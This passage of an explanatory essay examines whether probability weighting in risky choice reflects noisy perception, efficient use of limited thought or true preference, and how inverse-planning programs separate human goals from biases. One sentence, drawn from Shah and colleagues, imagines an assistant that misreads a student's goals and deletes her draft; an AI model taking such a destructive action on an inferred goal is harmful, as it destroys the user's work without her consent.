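- The weighted average is 0.6 × (−2.94) + 0.4 × (−0.53), or −1.98.
- Log-odds of −1.98 correspond to a probability of about 12%.

The same formula comes close to the rest of her curve:

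| True chance | Noisy estimate | Her weight (g = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 13% |
| 25% | 29% | 29% |
| 50% | 45% | 42% |
| 75% | 61% | 57% |
| 95% | 83% | 79% |

Other values of k and p₀ would give a different curve, so the match shows only that noise can produce the right shape. Written in terms of probabilities, the formula becomes

w(p) = αp^k / (αp^k + (1 − p)^k), with α = (p₀/(1 − p₀))^(1 − k)

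Economists had often used this function in prospect theory without deriving it from noise. A hybrid model that recovers it therefore cannot show whether it describes a taste or a blurred signal. (Khaw and colleagues derive it for the limiting case in which both variances are small. With more noise the formula changes, but the curve keeps its inverse-S shape unless too much uncertainty remains.)

The noise also makes choices vary. If σ = 1, then k = 0.6 implies ν = 0.82. The woman's estimate for the ticket would fall between about 8% and 18% on two thirds of occasions, and she would buy at $8 about 83% of the time. Most hybrid models have separate parameters for weighting and randomness, but here the same noise produces both.

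### Caution without curved utility

Khaw and colleagues' main model applies the same reasoning to money. A person chooses between a sure sum C and a chance p of a larger sum X, and wants only to maximise her expected wealth. She senses the logarithm of each sum with equal noise and moves both estimates towards the same typical sum. This shrinks the ratio between them from X/C to (X/C)^k. She therefore takes the gamble more often than not only if

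p·(X/C)^k > 1, or equivalently X/C > (1/p)^(1/k)

With an even chance and k = 0.8, a prize of $20 seems only 1.74 times as large as a sure $10. Half of 1.74 is less than 1, so she usually takes the $10. She becomes indifferent when the prize reaches $23.80. Against a sure $1, the prize has to reach $2.38, the same ratio. A smooth utility function over total wealth cannot produce this pattern, because it makes people almost neutral towards risk when the stakes are small enough. The noise account thus avoids Rabin's problem with small bets.

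Someone who perceives amounts of money imprecisely chooses as if her utility were x^k. Some or all of the curvature in x^0.88, the utility function estimated from Tversky and Kahneman's students, could therefore also come from noise. Debiasing keeps the utility function, so it would then preserve a distortion as if it were a preference. Abdellaoui and colleagues found similar utility functions with and without risk, but the same imprecise perception of money could have curved both.

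To test the model, Khaw and colleagues gave each of 20 Columbia University students several hundred choices between a sure sum and a gamble. The sure sum ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the gamble offered a 58% chance of one to four times as much. The awkward figures discouraged exact arithmetic. Each choice came up several times in random order, so the researchers could measure how often a student took the gamble in each one.

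The model predicts that this frequency depends only on the ratio X/C. The results came close, although the curve for $31.40 was flatter than the others. Khaw and colleagues also compared their model with standard ones in which a person has a curved utility function and random error enters only after she has valued each option. With parameters fitted to each student, the data favoured the noise model over its closest competitor by a factor of more than 10²⁶. Most of that advantage came from the choices used to fit the models, but the held-out choices alone still favoured it by a factor of roughly 36,000.

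Students who chose more randomly also tended to be more cautious. The noise model predicts this link, but standard models don't explain it. Researchers could look for a similar link between the temperature T and the weighting parameter g in a hybrid model. But Khaw and colleagues never varied the 58% chance, so their experiment provides evidence about noisy perception of money, not about probability weighting.

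### Experiments that change the noise

If a curve comes from noise, it should change when the noise changes. Khaw and colleagues cite several studies in which people became more cautious while holding letters or numbers in memory. They also cite a 2018 study in which the extra memory load made choices more random but had only a small, statistically insignificant effect on caution.

In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, Frydman and Jin (2020) assumed that the brain represents the most common amounts most precisely, and they varied which amounts participants had recently seen. Participants chose between a sure payment and a lottery, with payoffs from a narrow range in one condition and a wide range in the other. On the thirty choices that were identical in both conditions, an extra $1 in the sure payment raised the probability of choosing it by 18.6% in the narrow condition and 13.7% in the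 wide one. Participants also decided faster in the narrow condition.

*Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (2022), the published version, reports a second experiment in which people took more risk when large payoffs were more common. A stable risk preference shouldn't depend on the payoffs in earlier, unrelated choices, so these results are easier to explain by perception.

*On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting* (Frydman and Jin, 2023) extends the theory to probabilities and predicts that the distortions change with a person's expectations. In the paper's experiment, people's valuations responded more to probabilities they expected to meet often. This may partly explain why Peterson and colleagues' weighting curve changed from problem to problem.

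In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) ran online experiments with more than 3,000 participants in total and asked people how sure they were of their own judgments. After naming the sure sum that was worth as much to them as a lottery, participants stated how certain they were that their true valuation lay within a $1 window around that sum. They expressed some doubt in more than 80% of these decisions. The more doubt they expressed, the less the sums they named responded to the stated probabilities. When they expressed none, the median decision showed essentially no probability weighting.

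Enke and Graeber also made the lotteries harder to evaluate by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions or by adding stages. Participants' doubt rose and the weighting curve became flatter. Prospect theory doesn't explain why risk preferences would depend on how a probability is written. The same compression appeared when participants updated their beliefs from evidence, a task that has a correct answer and doesn't involve risk preferences.

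These results show that difficulty can increase weighting, but not that it causes all the weighting in simple problems. People who report no doubt may be those who calculate the average payout, and the others might not want to choose by that number even if they knew it. Enke and Graeber also leave open whether noise itself drives the answers or whether people respond to their own doubts. Someone who distrusts her judgment could deliberately name a middling price without misperceiving the numbers.

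*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* offers the broadest test, because it estimates how precisely people represent each probability without assuming a log-odds scale. It uses three kinds of data:

- 86 people judged what percentage of the dots on a screen had a particular colour.
- 75 people priced gambles.
- 153 people chose between gambles.

In each case, the estimated precision was highest near 0 and 100%, as on a log-odds scale. The model also predicted held-out data better than the standard weighting curves did. It is very flexible, with up to 403 parameters in the dot task, but it still did best after a penalty for the number of parameters.

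The study also refines the simple derivation by showing that most of the bias in the dot judgments came from uneven precision, not from a pull towards a typical value. If a signal suggests 5% but could be off by 1 in log-odds in either direction, the true chance could be about 2% or about 13%. These average around 7%, so the best estimate is above 5% even without any expectation about typical probabilities.

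Expectations also affected estimates. In a new experiment, 26 people saw dot proportions that clustered around two values, and their estimates shifted towards both clusters. The estimated precision stayed highest near the ends of the range. Overestimating a small share of black dots doesn't reflect a preference for black dots, so a similar distortion in this task supports the perceptual explanation of weighting in gambles. It doesn't prove that explanation, because a taste for long shots could produce a similar curve.

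### What the buyer would choose with a better signal

If noise explains all of the woman's weighting and she values money linearly, she pays $8 because the ticket seems worth about $12. With a precise sense of 5%, she would value it at $5 and decline. Khaw and colleagues say that people like her often fail to choose what best serves their true objectives. For an adviser's purposes, the purchase is therefore an error, even though her way of estimating is the best available given the noisy signal. It reduces her errors overall across the chances she usually meets, but it makes her overpay for long shots, so someone who sells only long shots can profit.

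The debiasing adviser would also tell her to decline, but under the noise account he could try the gentler remedy of giving her clearer information. He could point out that 20 such tickets cost $160 and win $100 on average. If she then loses interest, her first purchase probably reflected a poor impression of the odds. If she still wants one ticket, it becomes more plausible that she really likes the gamble. This approach is more respectful than showing her a false probability, as Nizri and colleagues' display does.

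Removing the noise need not make a person neutral towards risk. In Khaw and colleagues' model, she maximises the expected utility of her total wealth. The predictions leave out her utility function only because it is nearly linear over small sums, and over large sums it can make her more cautious. Frydman and Jin also estimate a version of their model that includes both noisy perception and real risk aversion.

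In Enke and Graeber's model, a person gets a noisy signal of the price that would maximise their expected utility, whatever their utility function is. Without noise, a man with u(x) = √x would price a 50% chance of $100 at $25. If he finds the question hard and his answer gives a weight of 0.6 to this price and 0.4 to a default of $50, he says $35. Removing the noise would lower his price to $25, further from the $50 that a risk-neutral person would give.

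The modeller has to decide what the signal is about. Khaw and colleagues choose expected wealth for small stakes, and Enke and Graeber choose expected utility. Someone who agrees with Buchak could choose risk-weighted expected utility instead, and some weighting would then remain without the noise. Enke and Graeber's finding about people without doubts suggests that little would remain for the typical participant, but that finding is a median, so we can't be certain it applies to the woman with the ticket.

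### Stable differences and rival explanations

Some people are consistently more cautious than others, which could reflect either preference or noise, because imprecision can also be a stable trait. In Enke and Graeber's data, a person's reported uncertainty was fairly consistent across repeated decisions of the same kind, with a correlation of about 0.7. Khaw and colleagues cite a replication of their experiment in which people who were worse at comparing clouds of dots also made more random and more cautious choices.

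However, Frydman and Jin estimated each participant's noise both from risky choices and from a task of judging whether a number was above or below a reference number, and the rank correlation between the two estimates was only 0.30. Measurement error may have weakened the correlation, but a value this low is compatible with substantial differences in taste. Khaw and colleagues' students also did not all fall close to the single predicted line relating randomness to caution. The model fits better if each student has different expectations about payoffs, but nobody observes those expectations, so differences in taste could be mistaken for differences in expectations.

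Other models produce the same curve without any misperception of 5%. Suppose a woman prices the ticket at $5 four times out of five, and otherwise picks a number at random between $0 and $100. Her average price is $14, close to what the ticket buyer would pay, although most of her answers show no weighting. Asking her the same question repeatedly would reveal this pattern, which is one reason Khaw and colleagues want researchers to model every response, not only the average or the median.

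*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) attributes apparent weighting to the difficulty of comparing a lottery with a list of sure payments. This predicts that the pattern can reverse when the question changes. Suppose the woman is asked what chance of $100 would be as good as a sure $5. If she weights probabilities by the log-odds curve above, a chance of about 1% should be enough, because 1% feels like 5% to her. If she instead finds the comparison hard, her answer should move towards the middle of the probability scale and exceed 5%, so she would seem to underweight small chances. An adviser who had corrected her weighting function based on her prices would then be correcting in the wrong direction.

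Noise in the perception of numbers can itself make people's answers depend on how a question is asked. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, argue that this noise explains why the size of the stakes affects people's risk attitudes more when they name a price than when they choose between two options. Whether or not that explanation is right, an adviser can't assume that a curve fitted to one kind of question will describe a person's answers to another.

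*What are we weighting for?* (2020) attributes weighting to doubt about the stated probability rather than noisy perception. It treats the inverse-S curve as caution by people who use formal models and give extreme events more weight than the models' declared probabilities do. The woman has little reason for such caution in a lottery with 20 tickets and one prize. If the 5% came from a bank's forecast, she might be right to think the true chance could be higher, and an adviser who removed her weighting would be asking her to trust the forecast too much.

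## The view that apparent biases make good use of limited thought

Even if the woman with the ticket had a precise sense of 5%, she would still have to combine it with the prize and the price, which takes time she could spend on something else. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, take this time into account when judging a decision. On their account, a person who saves effort by accepting a few mistakes may be deciding as well as a human brain allows.

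### Counting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths score each rule for making decisions by the following formula:

value of a rule = expected utility of the choices it produces − expected cost of using it

The resource-rational rule is the one with the highest value among those a human brain can carry out, after subtracting the value of the time and attention it takes away from other decisions. A departure from expected utility is rational in this sense if avoiding it would take time and attention worth more than the resulting improvement in the decision.

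Suppose that buying the ticket at $8 is a $3 mistake, and that the woman's quick impressions lead to a mistake of this size in one offer out of ten. These mistakes cost her an average of 30 cents per offer. If a careful calculation takes a minute that she values at 50 cents, she does better with quick impressions, even though they lead to a mistake on this ticket. She might do better still by calculating only for long shots, but choosing between rules takes effort too.

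She doesn't have to compare the rules herself. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, development and learning have already produced good rules for most decisions, though they don't expect these to be perfect. They describe their approach as a method for building models of the mind, not a new standard for judging people. Lieder (2020) goes further in a summary of his doctoral thesis and redefines human rationality as making the best use of the mind's limited resources. By that definition, the woman could be fully rational and still overpay for the ticket.

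### Imagining a few outcomes

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu apply this idea to gambles in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. They assume people judge an option by imagining some of its possible outcomes, and ask which outcomes a person should imagine if she has time for only a few.

Imagining outcomes according to their true probabilities works badly when a rare outcome matters a lot. In Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, someone who imagines one outcome has a five in six chance of overlooking death. She would have to imagine 51 outcomes to refuse the game at least 99.99% of the time. For a disaster with a one in a million chance, she would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of considering it.

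Lieder and colleagues propose utility-weighted sampling instead. The chance of imagining an outcome o is proportional to

p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

where ū is the utility she expects from similar decisions. Extreme outcomes therefore come to mind more often than their probabilities warrant. She partly corrects for this by giving each imagined outcome a weight of 1/|u(o) − ū| when she averages them. The resulting estimate is too high or too low on average, but it varies less from one occasion to the next. Lieder and colleagues show that this sampling rule minimises the variation. They put variation first because the average error shrinks faster as the number of imagined outcomes grows. This argument is weakest for two or three outcomes, where the distortion is largest.

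For the ticket at $8, buying leaves the woman $92 better off with a 5% chance and $8 worse off with a 95% chance. If money has linear utility and ū is 0, the two products are 0.05 × 92 = 4.6 and 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. Winning therefore makes up 4.6/12.2, or 38%, of what she imagines. The corrected average depends on how many outcomes she considers:

| Outcomes imagined | Average value she puts on the ticket |
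|---|---|
| 1 | $38 |
| 2 | $18 |
| 3 | $11 |
| 4 | $8.50 |
| No limit | $5 |

Her fitted value of $13 falls between the results for two and three outcomes. Even if she had no taste for long shots, she would overvalue the ticket on average because she stopped thinking early.

However, she usually would not buy it. With two imagined outcomes, she values the ticket at $100 in 14% of cases, at $8 in 47% and at nothing in 39%. If she flips a coin when the price equals her estimate, she buys 38% of the time. If she instead imagined two outcomes according to their true probabilities and took the plain average, she would buy only when at least one was a win, which happens about 10% of the time. Buying less often is better at this price, but at $4, where the ticket is a bargain, she would still buy only about 10% of the time, compared with 56% under utility-weighted sampling.

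By this rule, she buys more than half the time only if the price is below the average payout. To explain why most people prefer a long shot to its average payout, Lieder and colleagues add noise to the perceived utilities. The noise reverses small differences more often than large ones, so the likely small loss influences decisions less than the unlikely large gain does. Their explanation of why people consistently like long shots therefore depends on both the noise and the choice of what to imagine.

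On 60 problems from a choice-prediction competition, the model had a squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.084 for cumulative prospect theory. A version of prospect theory with random choice did better than both, at 0.012. More distinctive evidence comes from experiments by Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan and colleagues, in which people learned from experience that one option had equal chances of paying 40 points or nothing, and another had equal chances of losing 40 points or nothing. The extreme outcomes came to mind first more often than the equally frequent zeros, and people took more risks for gains than for losses. A weighting function that takes only a probability as input cannot overweight one 50% chance and underweight another.

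If the extremity of outcomes drives the weighting, the w(p) in a hybrid model averages over prizes of different sizes. The sampling rule for choices between two gambles also depends on how far apart their outcomes are, which could help explain why Peterson and colleagues found that the weighting of one gamble changes with the other gamble.

### Weighting that corrects another distortion

Herold and Netzer (2015), in *Second-best Probability Weighting*, give a different reason to leave weighting alone, which is that it may compensate for a value function that distorts payoffs. They consider offers of a gain x with probability p and a loss y otherwise. Accepting increases the average payoff if the odds p/(1 − p) exceed y/x. Someone whose value function v flattens out for large amounts undervalues large payoffs, and compares the odds with v(y)/v(x) instead. When an offer with a large gain is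 roughly fair, the gain has a low probability, so she can offset part of her mistake by overweighting low probabilities.

Suppose someone considers an offer with a 10% chance of gaining 16 and a 90% chance of losing 1. She values gains and losses by their square roots, and also takes the square root of the odds. The odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3, so she treats the 10% chance as 25%.

| How she evaluates the offer | Calculation | Choice |
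|---|---|---|
| True payoffs and probabilities | 0.10 × 16 − 0.90 × 1 = +0.70 | accept |
| Square roots, true probabilities | 0.10 × 4 − 0.90 × 1 = −0.50 | refuse |
| Square roots, weighted probabilities | 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = +0.25 | accept |

An adviser who corrected only the weighting would make her refuse a good offer. The debiasing procedure of Bleichrodt and colleagues makes this kind of correction.

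But Herold and Netzer can treat the curve as a distortion because they measure payoffs in biological fitness, such as expected offspring, whereas Bleichrodt and colleagues treat it as the person's preference. If gaining 16 really is only four times as good for her as gaining 1, and losses follow the same curve, refusing serves her better on average, and the adviser was right to remove the weighting. The same fitted model therefore supports both recommendations, depending on whether the curve is treated as a distortion or a preference.

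The argument also justifies less weighting than people show. Weighting can compensate perfectly only if the value function is a power function, and the ideal weighting then raises the odds to the same power. With the exponent of 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for their students, a 5% chance should count as about 7%, but the students gave it a weight of 13%. To compensate for their loss aversion of 2.25 as well, they would have to treat an even chance of a gain as about 69%, but they gave it a weight of 42%. The ticket buyer values money linearly, so she has no curvature to compensate for.

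If probability weighting compensates for the value function, people with more curved value functions should weight probabilities more strongly. Herold and Netzer calculated this correlation from published estimates for 45 countries and found that it was 0.23 for gains and 0.02 for losses. In two studies of individuals, with 10 and 16 participants, the correlation was close to zero. They call for more research.

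Steiner and Stewart (2016), in *Perceiving Prospects Properly*, also start with noise in how people process information, but find a different use for weighting. Someone who picks the option that looks best tends to pick one she has overestimated. Suppose two options are each worth $10, and she is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each by $2. On average, she will value the option she chooses at $11, even though her estimate of each one is right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. Steiner and Stewart show that the best correction in their model overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. An adviser who removed the weighting but left the noise would reintroduce the winner's curse.

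### Shortcuts that suit an environment

Other theories explain the bias by the situations people usually meet. In decision by sampling, which the psychologists Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006, a person judges a quantity by its rank among examples that come to mind. Suppose she thinks of the chances 1%, 3%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The ticket's 5% ranks above two of the ten, so it feels like 20%. Stewart and colleagues argue that people encounter very low and very high chances more often than middling ones, which would produce an inverse-S curve. The theory requires only simple comparisons, so it explains how someone could judge a chance with little thought, though it doesn't by itself show that she judges it well.

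The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others who study ecological rationality go further, arguing that a simple rule can use the structure of an environment to beat a more complicated calculation, even when thinking takes no time or effort. A rule that ignores most of the evidence is less likely to be fitted to chance patterns.

His priority heuristic, published with Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig in 2006, applies this approach to gambles. For gains, it has three steps:

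1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the option with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, take the option where the worst outcome is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the option with the larger prize.

If the woman compares the ticket with a certain $8, the worst outcomes differ by $8, which is less than a tenth of $100. The chances of those outcomes, 95% and 100%, differ by five points, so she goes by the prize and buys. She would buy at any price below $10, so a hybrid model might give the 5% chance a weight of about 0.10 even though she never weighted it. This rule probably doesn't describe most people, though. Its squared error on the competition problems that Lieder and colleagues used was 0.144, the highest of the models mentioned here.

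In *Probability weighting and Ergodicity Economics*, the physicist Ole Peters doubts that there is a bias to explain. He describes probability weighting as a mismatch between the experimenter's model and the decision maker's. Outside the laboratory, people have to estimate probabilities by counting. An event that happened on 68 of 680 days has an estimated chance of 10%, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. A cautious person might add one standard error to every estimate and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. Before rescaling, this raises the 10% estimate by about an eighth, but it raises the estimate for an event seen on only four of those days by half, from 0.6% to 0.9%.

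Peters also argues that experimenters look at the average across many people when they should look at how one person's wealth grows over time. Suppose each round of a bet is equally likely to increase a person's wealth by 50% or reduce it by 40%. The average gain is 5% per round, but one win and one loss leave her with 1.5 × 0.6, or 90%, of what she started with, so a sensible person may refuse the bet.

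Neither argument gives the woman much reason to buy. She knows the exact chance, so she doesn't have to estimate it from a limited record. If she had $10,000 and wanted her wealth to grow as fast as possible over time, she would pay at most about $4.98 for the ticket. Giving extra weight to a rare prize makes people less cautious about long shots, even though Peters calls the inverse-S curve a precautionary principle.

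### Whether the right costs can excuse anything

Critics of resource-rational analysis often object that a researcher can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing suitable costs of thinking. The woman's purchase is efficient if working out the ticket's average payout would cost her more than $3, and wasteful if it would cost less. Someone who knows only that she bought the ticket could assume either. The cost of thinking is therefore another unknown, alongside the values and biases that Armstrong and Mindermann say choices alone cannot separate.

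Lieder and Griffiths reply that assumptions about the mind's limits should come from evidence about those limits. Researchers may revise the assumptions when a model predicts badly, but should stop once they are realistic, even if people still fall well short of optimal. Researchers can then use the method to find inefficiency. In work on planning that Lieder and Griffiths cite, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and matched the best strategy about 55% of the time. In simple perceptual judgments, people gathered more information than was worthwhile.

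The method has also made a successful prediction. A computer searched for efficient ways to choose between several bets when looking up each payoff took effort. It found a shortcut that nobody had described before, in which a person checks only what each bet pays in the most likely event and stops at the first payoff that is good enough. A follow-up experiment found that people used this shortcut in the kind of problem where it was efficient, so the theory can do more than excuse known behaviour. But the researchers could watch participants search because they had to click to reveal each payoff, and a record of which tickets a woman bought doesn't include that evidence of her thinking.

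The size of the stakes provides another test. If people overvalue long shots to save effort, they should think harder when more money is involved, and their prices should move towards the average payout, as in the table for utility-weighted sampling. Lieder and Griffiths cite studies in which higher payments improved repeated choices. Yet the students in Beijing who could earn three months' income in one session still priced a 5% chance at three times its average payout. As master's students, they could presumably have calculated that average by multiplying the prize by 5%, so the result suggests that saving effort isn't the whole explanation.

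### Advice from someone with more time to think

A rule that is efficient in the situations that shaped it may not be efficient in the ones a person faces now. Lieder and colleagues simulated people deciding whether to buy a $2 ticket for the American Powerball lottery, assuming it was worth $1 on average. The simulated people bought the ticket almost half the time. They also bought insurance 37% of the time when it was priced at 130% of its expected value. The same habit of imagining extreme outcomes might keep them from riding a motorcycle without a helmet, but that doesn't make the lottery ticket a good purchase.

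A rule may also be efficient for goals that the person doesn't have. Armstrong and Mindermann object that evolution's goals are not ours. People who use contraception have fewer children, but they are not failing to get what they want. This objection counts against treating a bias as a preference on the grounds that it increased fitness as Herold and Netzer measure it. It doesn't apply in the same way to Lieder and Griffiths, whose formula uses the person's own utility. But they have to assume what that utility is before they can work out which rule serves it best, so we can't infer what the person values from the efficiency of a rule.

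An adviser need not follow the woman's shortcut, even if it serves her own goals. She saves effort by not calculating, but software can multiply 5% by $100 with almost no computation. Lieder and Griffiths note that large changes in a person's mental limits may require a new analysis. When thinking takes no time or effort, their formula becomes ordinary expected utility. If the woman values money linearly and wants nothing else from the gamble, the adviser should tell her that the ticket is worth $5 and save her the time of working it out. On Buchak's view, by contrast, the weighting remains part of how she wants to take risks, however much help she has.

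An adviser may still have reasons to keep some shortcuts. If Gigerenzer is right that a simple rule can forecast better than a complex one, more computing power is no reason to abandon the simple one where the chances are unknown. And if the woman will have to decide alone next time, a slightly inaccurate rule she can remember may help her more than a calculation she can't repeat.

People can also benefit from paying extra attention to rare outcomes without overvaluing them. In a model by Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024), the mind does best by sampling low-probability events more often than they occur, but the effect on choices depends on how the person understands the risk. Someone who knows that rare events are over-represented in her thoughts can allow for it. An adviser could therefore raise a rare surgical complication early, so that the patient doesn't overlook it, and still use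 its true probability when comparing the treatments.

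## How inverse planning decides which deviations are errors

Software can't do the woman's arithmetic for her without information about what she wants. AI researchers have written programs meant to infer this from people's actions, using Bayesian inverse planning. The programmer writes a model of how a person with given goals would act, and the program uses it to find the goals that best explain what she did. If the model includes biases, the program can infer that she wanted one thing and did another.

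### Working backwards from actions

Let θ stand for everything about the person that the programmer leaves open, such as her goals, her beliefs, her biases and how randomly she acts. Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible each combination was before anyone watched her. The middle term is how likely a person with that combination would be to act as she did. Their product, rescaled to sum to 1 across all combinations, is the posterior, the plausibility of each combination after observing her actions. A combination with a prior of zero stays at zero, so the program can never detect a bias that the programmer left out.

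*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. If the model allows for people underestimating how long work takes, the program can infer that she wanted to finish on time. If the only bias it allows for is impatience, the program might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that inference might delete her draft so that she can write it again.

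If the planner model can't produce a behaviour, inverse planning must attribute it to either the inferred goals or noise. A program that allowed for no bias except noise could explain the $8 ticket by a utility function such as x^1.48, which makes large prizes disproportionately attractive, or by a slip, but not by her misjudging a 5% chance.

### The doughnut shop and the café

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for two kinds of mistake, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. Their simulated people divide the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd. This hyperbolic discounting makes choices reverse much as present bias does. With k = 1 and steps of a day, a simulated person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

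A naive person doesn't foresee these reversals, while a sophisticated one does and plans around them. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice, who is naive, and Beth, who is sophisticated. Both are walking through a small town looking for lunch. To put numbers on the example, suppose that k = 1, a doughnut is worth 10 to each of them, and a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 24. One doughnut shop is three steps away, and another is four steps away, on the short route to the café.

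| Option | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second shop |
|---|---|---|
| First doughnut shop, 3 steps | 2.5 | |
| Second doughnut shop, 4 steps | 2.0 | 10 |
| Café by the short route, 6 steps | 3.4 | 8 |
| Café by a detour, 8 steps | 2.7 | |

Alice sets out for the café by the short route. When she reaches the second doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth more to her than a café meal two steps away, so she goes in. Beth knows she would do the same on that route, so she takes the detour, which is still worth slightly more to her than going to the first doughnut shop.

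Alice's path is puzzling to an observer who sees nothing else, because the first shop was closer if she wanted a doughnut, and she should have kept walking if she wanted the café. Evans and colleagues' program infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, and with the numbers above, the café's value must lie between 17.5 and 30. Below that range she would have gone to the first shop, and above it she would have resisted the second.

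In the most interesting case, the same person makes three trips, ending up with doughnuts twice and taking the detour to the café once. A program that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. A program that does allow for it assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. That probability depends on the prior, and is higher if the prior treats very random behaviour as unlikely.

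Evans and colleagues asked 50 people to judge the same three trips, and 54% thought the traveler preferred the café. They present this as agreement with the program, but the margin of error was seven percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. Their other experiments show clearer agreement. In one, 120 people first saw two trips that suggested a liking for the café, and they rated temptation as the best explanation of both Alice's path and Beth's. In another, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations and more often mentioned tastes or false beliefs, such as Alice not knowing about the closer shop. The program ranked the same three types of explanation highest.

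These results show that the program can explain behaviour roughly as people do. But people may share the assumption that giving in to temptation is a lapse, and a program that matches their judgments will then reproduce that assumption. Evans and colleagues list finding a different standard as a priority for further work. They also define preference as utility before discounting, so every simulated person who discounts the future departs from her preferences by definition. Whether impatience should count as an error is a separate dispute.

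Knowing a person's bias does not always reveal their goal, either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone who can buy a gym membership at a cost of 1, exercise at a cost of 16, and then enjoy benefits worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she buys the membership. At the gym, exercise and its benefits are worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of people who discount in this way generally reveals too little about their rewards to identify the best policy. They add that "best" has no single meaning for someone whose ranking of the options changes partway through.

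### Learning the planner from data

Since nobody has a full list of human biases, one might hope to learn the planner from data as well. Shah and colleagues tried this with a neural network that takes in a maze and its rewards and returns a plan. They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that this cannot work without further assumptions, so they made some. One was that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tested two ways of supplying the rest:

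- The program knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, and learns her planner from those.
- The program knows none of her rewards, but starts with a planner trained to imitate a perfectly rational person and adjusts it to fit her behaviour.

The demonstrators were simulated. Some were rational, and others were naive or sophisticated about their own impatience, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also came in a noisy version. The program inferred each demonstrator's rewards, and Shah and colleagues then measured how much true reward someone could collect by planning perfectly for the inferred ones. The averages were:

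| What the program assumed | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The person is rational apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, starting from rationality | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, without either assumption | 2.6% |

The last program learned the planner and the rewards together from a random start. It recovered almost nothing of what the demonstrators wanted, yet it was the best at predicting their moves in new mazes. For a rational demonstrator, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the program that started from rationality. Its share of the reward was 2.6% for every type of demonstrator. That would happen if the network had learned to predict moves while largely ignoring the rewards, like the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

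When no rewards are known, inverse planning therefore relies mostly on the assumption that people are nearly rational to separate preferences from errors. This assumption rules out the interpretation that a person plans perfectly to get what she least wants. But the programmer has to define rational planning before the network can start close to it. The ticket buyer's weighting will initially count as a departure from rationality if he trains the initial planner to maximise expected money, but it can fit a rational planner if he trains it to maximise Buchak's risk-weighted utility.

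In the other approach, the answer depends on the tasks with known rewards. Suppose the woman plays a practice game for tokens, and the programmer assumes that she wants as many tokens as possible. If she overpays for long shots in the game, the program infers that her planner overweights small chances and applies this to the ticket. Someone who thinks she likes long shots would deny that tokens were her only reward in the game.

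Shah and colleagues were cautious about their results because the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation. The program recovered 98.1% of the reward with an exact model of a rational demonstrator, and 86.9% with a learned planner and some rewards known. The exact rational model also did better than the learned planners for biased demonstrators who acted without noise, but it did much worse for most of the noisy ones, so its advantage depends on people being unusually consistent.

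### Biases that reveal goals

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that some biases make a person's goals easier to infer than if the person were perfectly rational, provided that the observer knows the bias.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver who has to merge into traffic. If she plans far ahead, she merges between the same two cars however much she cares about speed, so an observer can infer little about that preference from her behaviour. If she looks only a few steps ahead and cares a lot about speed, she tries to overtake by driving off the road. They simulated drivers with four possible sets of preferences and an observer who knew how far ahead each driver planned. The observer learned almost nothing when the driver planned seven steps ahead, but when she planned three steps ahead, the observer's probability for her true preferences rose from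 25% to about 50% on a geometric average.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than making no inference. If a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because she never considers a larger one farther away, an observer who assumes she is rational apart from noise will conclude that she values the small reward about as much as the large one. Across simulated problems, this standard assumption often led to worse estimates than the observer had before watching. In many cases, the observer needed to know only the type of bias, not its exact strength. But observing behaviour alone doesn't guarantee that the observer will identify the right type.

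Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because they could not check the method's answers on real people without knowing what those people wanted, and finding that out would require assumptions about the biases being studied. They call a person irrational if her way of planning ever produces less expected reward than the best plan. This definition determines in advance how to classify two parts of prospect theory.

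In Chan and colleagues' "prospect bias", a person counts losses more heavily than gains. They point out that she acts exactly like a rational person with different rewards. She counts as irrational only because they chose her true rewards before applying the bias. They model "illusion of control" inside the planner by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For a gamble with two outcomes, this is a probability weighting function, and with n = 0.6 a 5% chance counts as about 15%. The ticket buyer would count as irrational under either model, for a reason that no observation of her could disprove.

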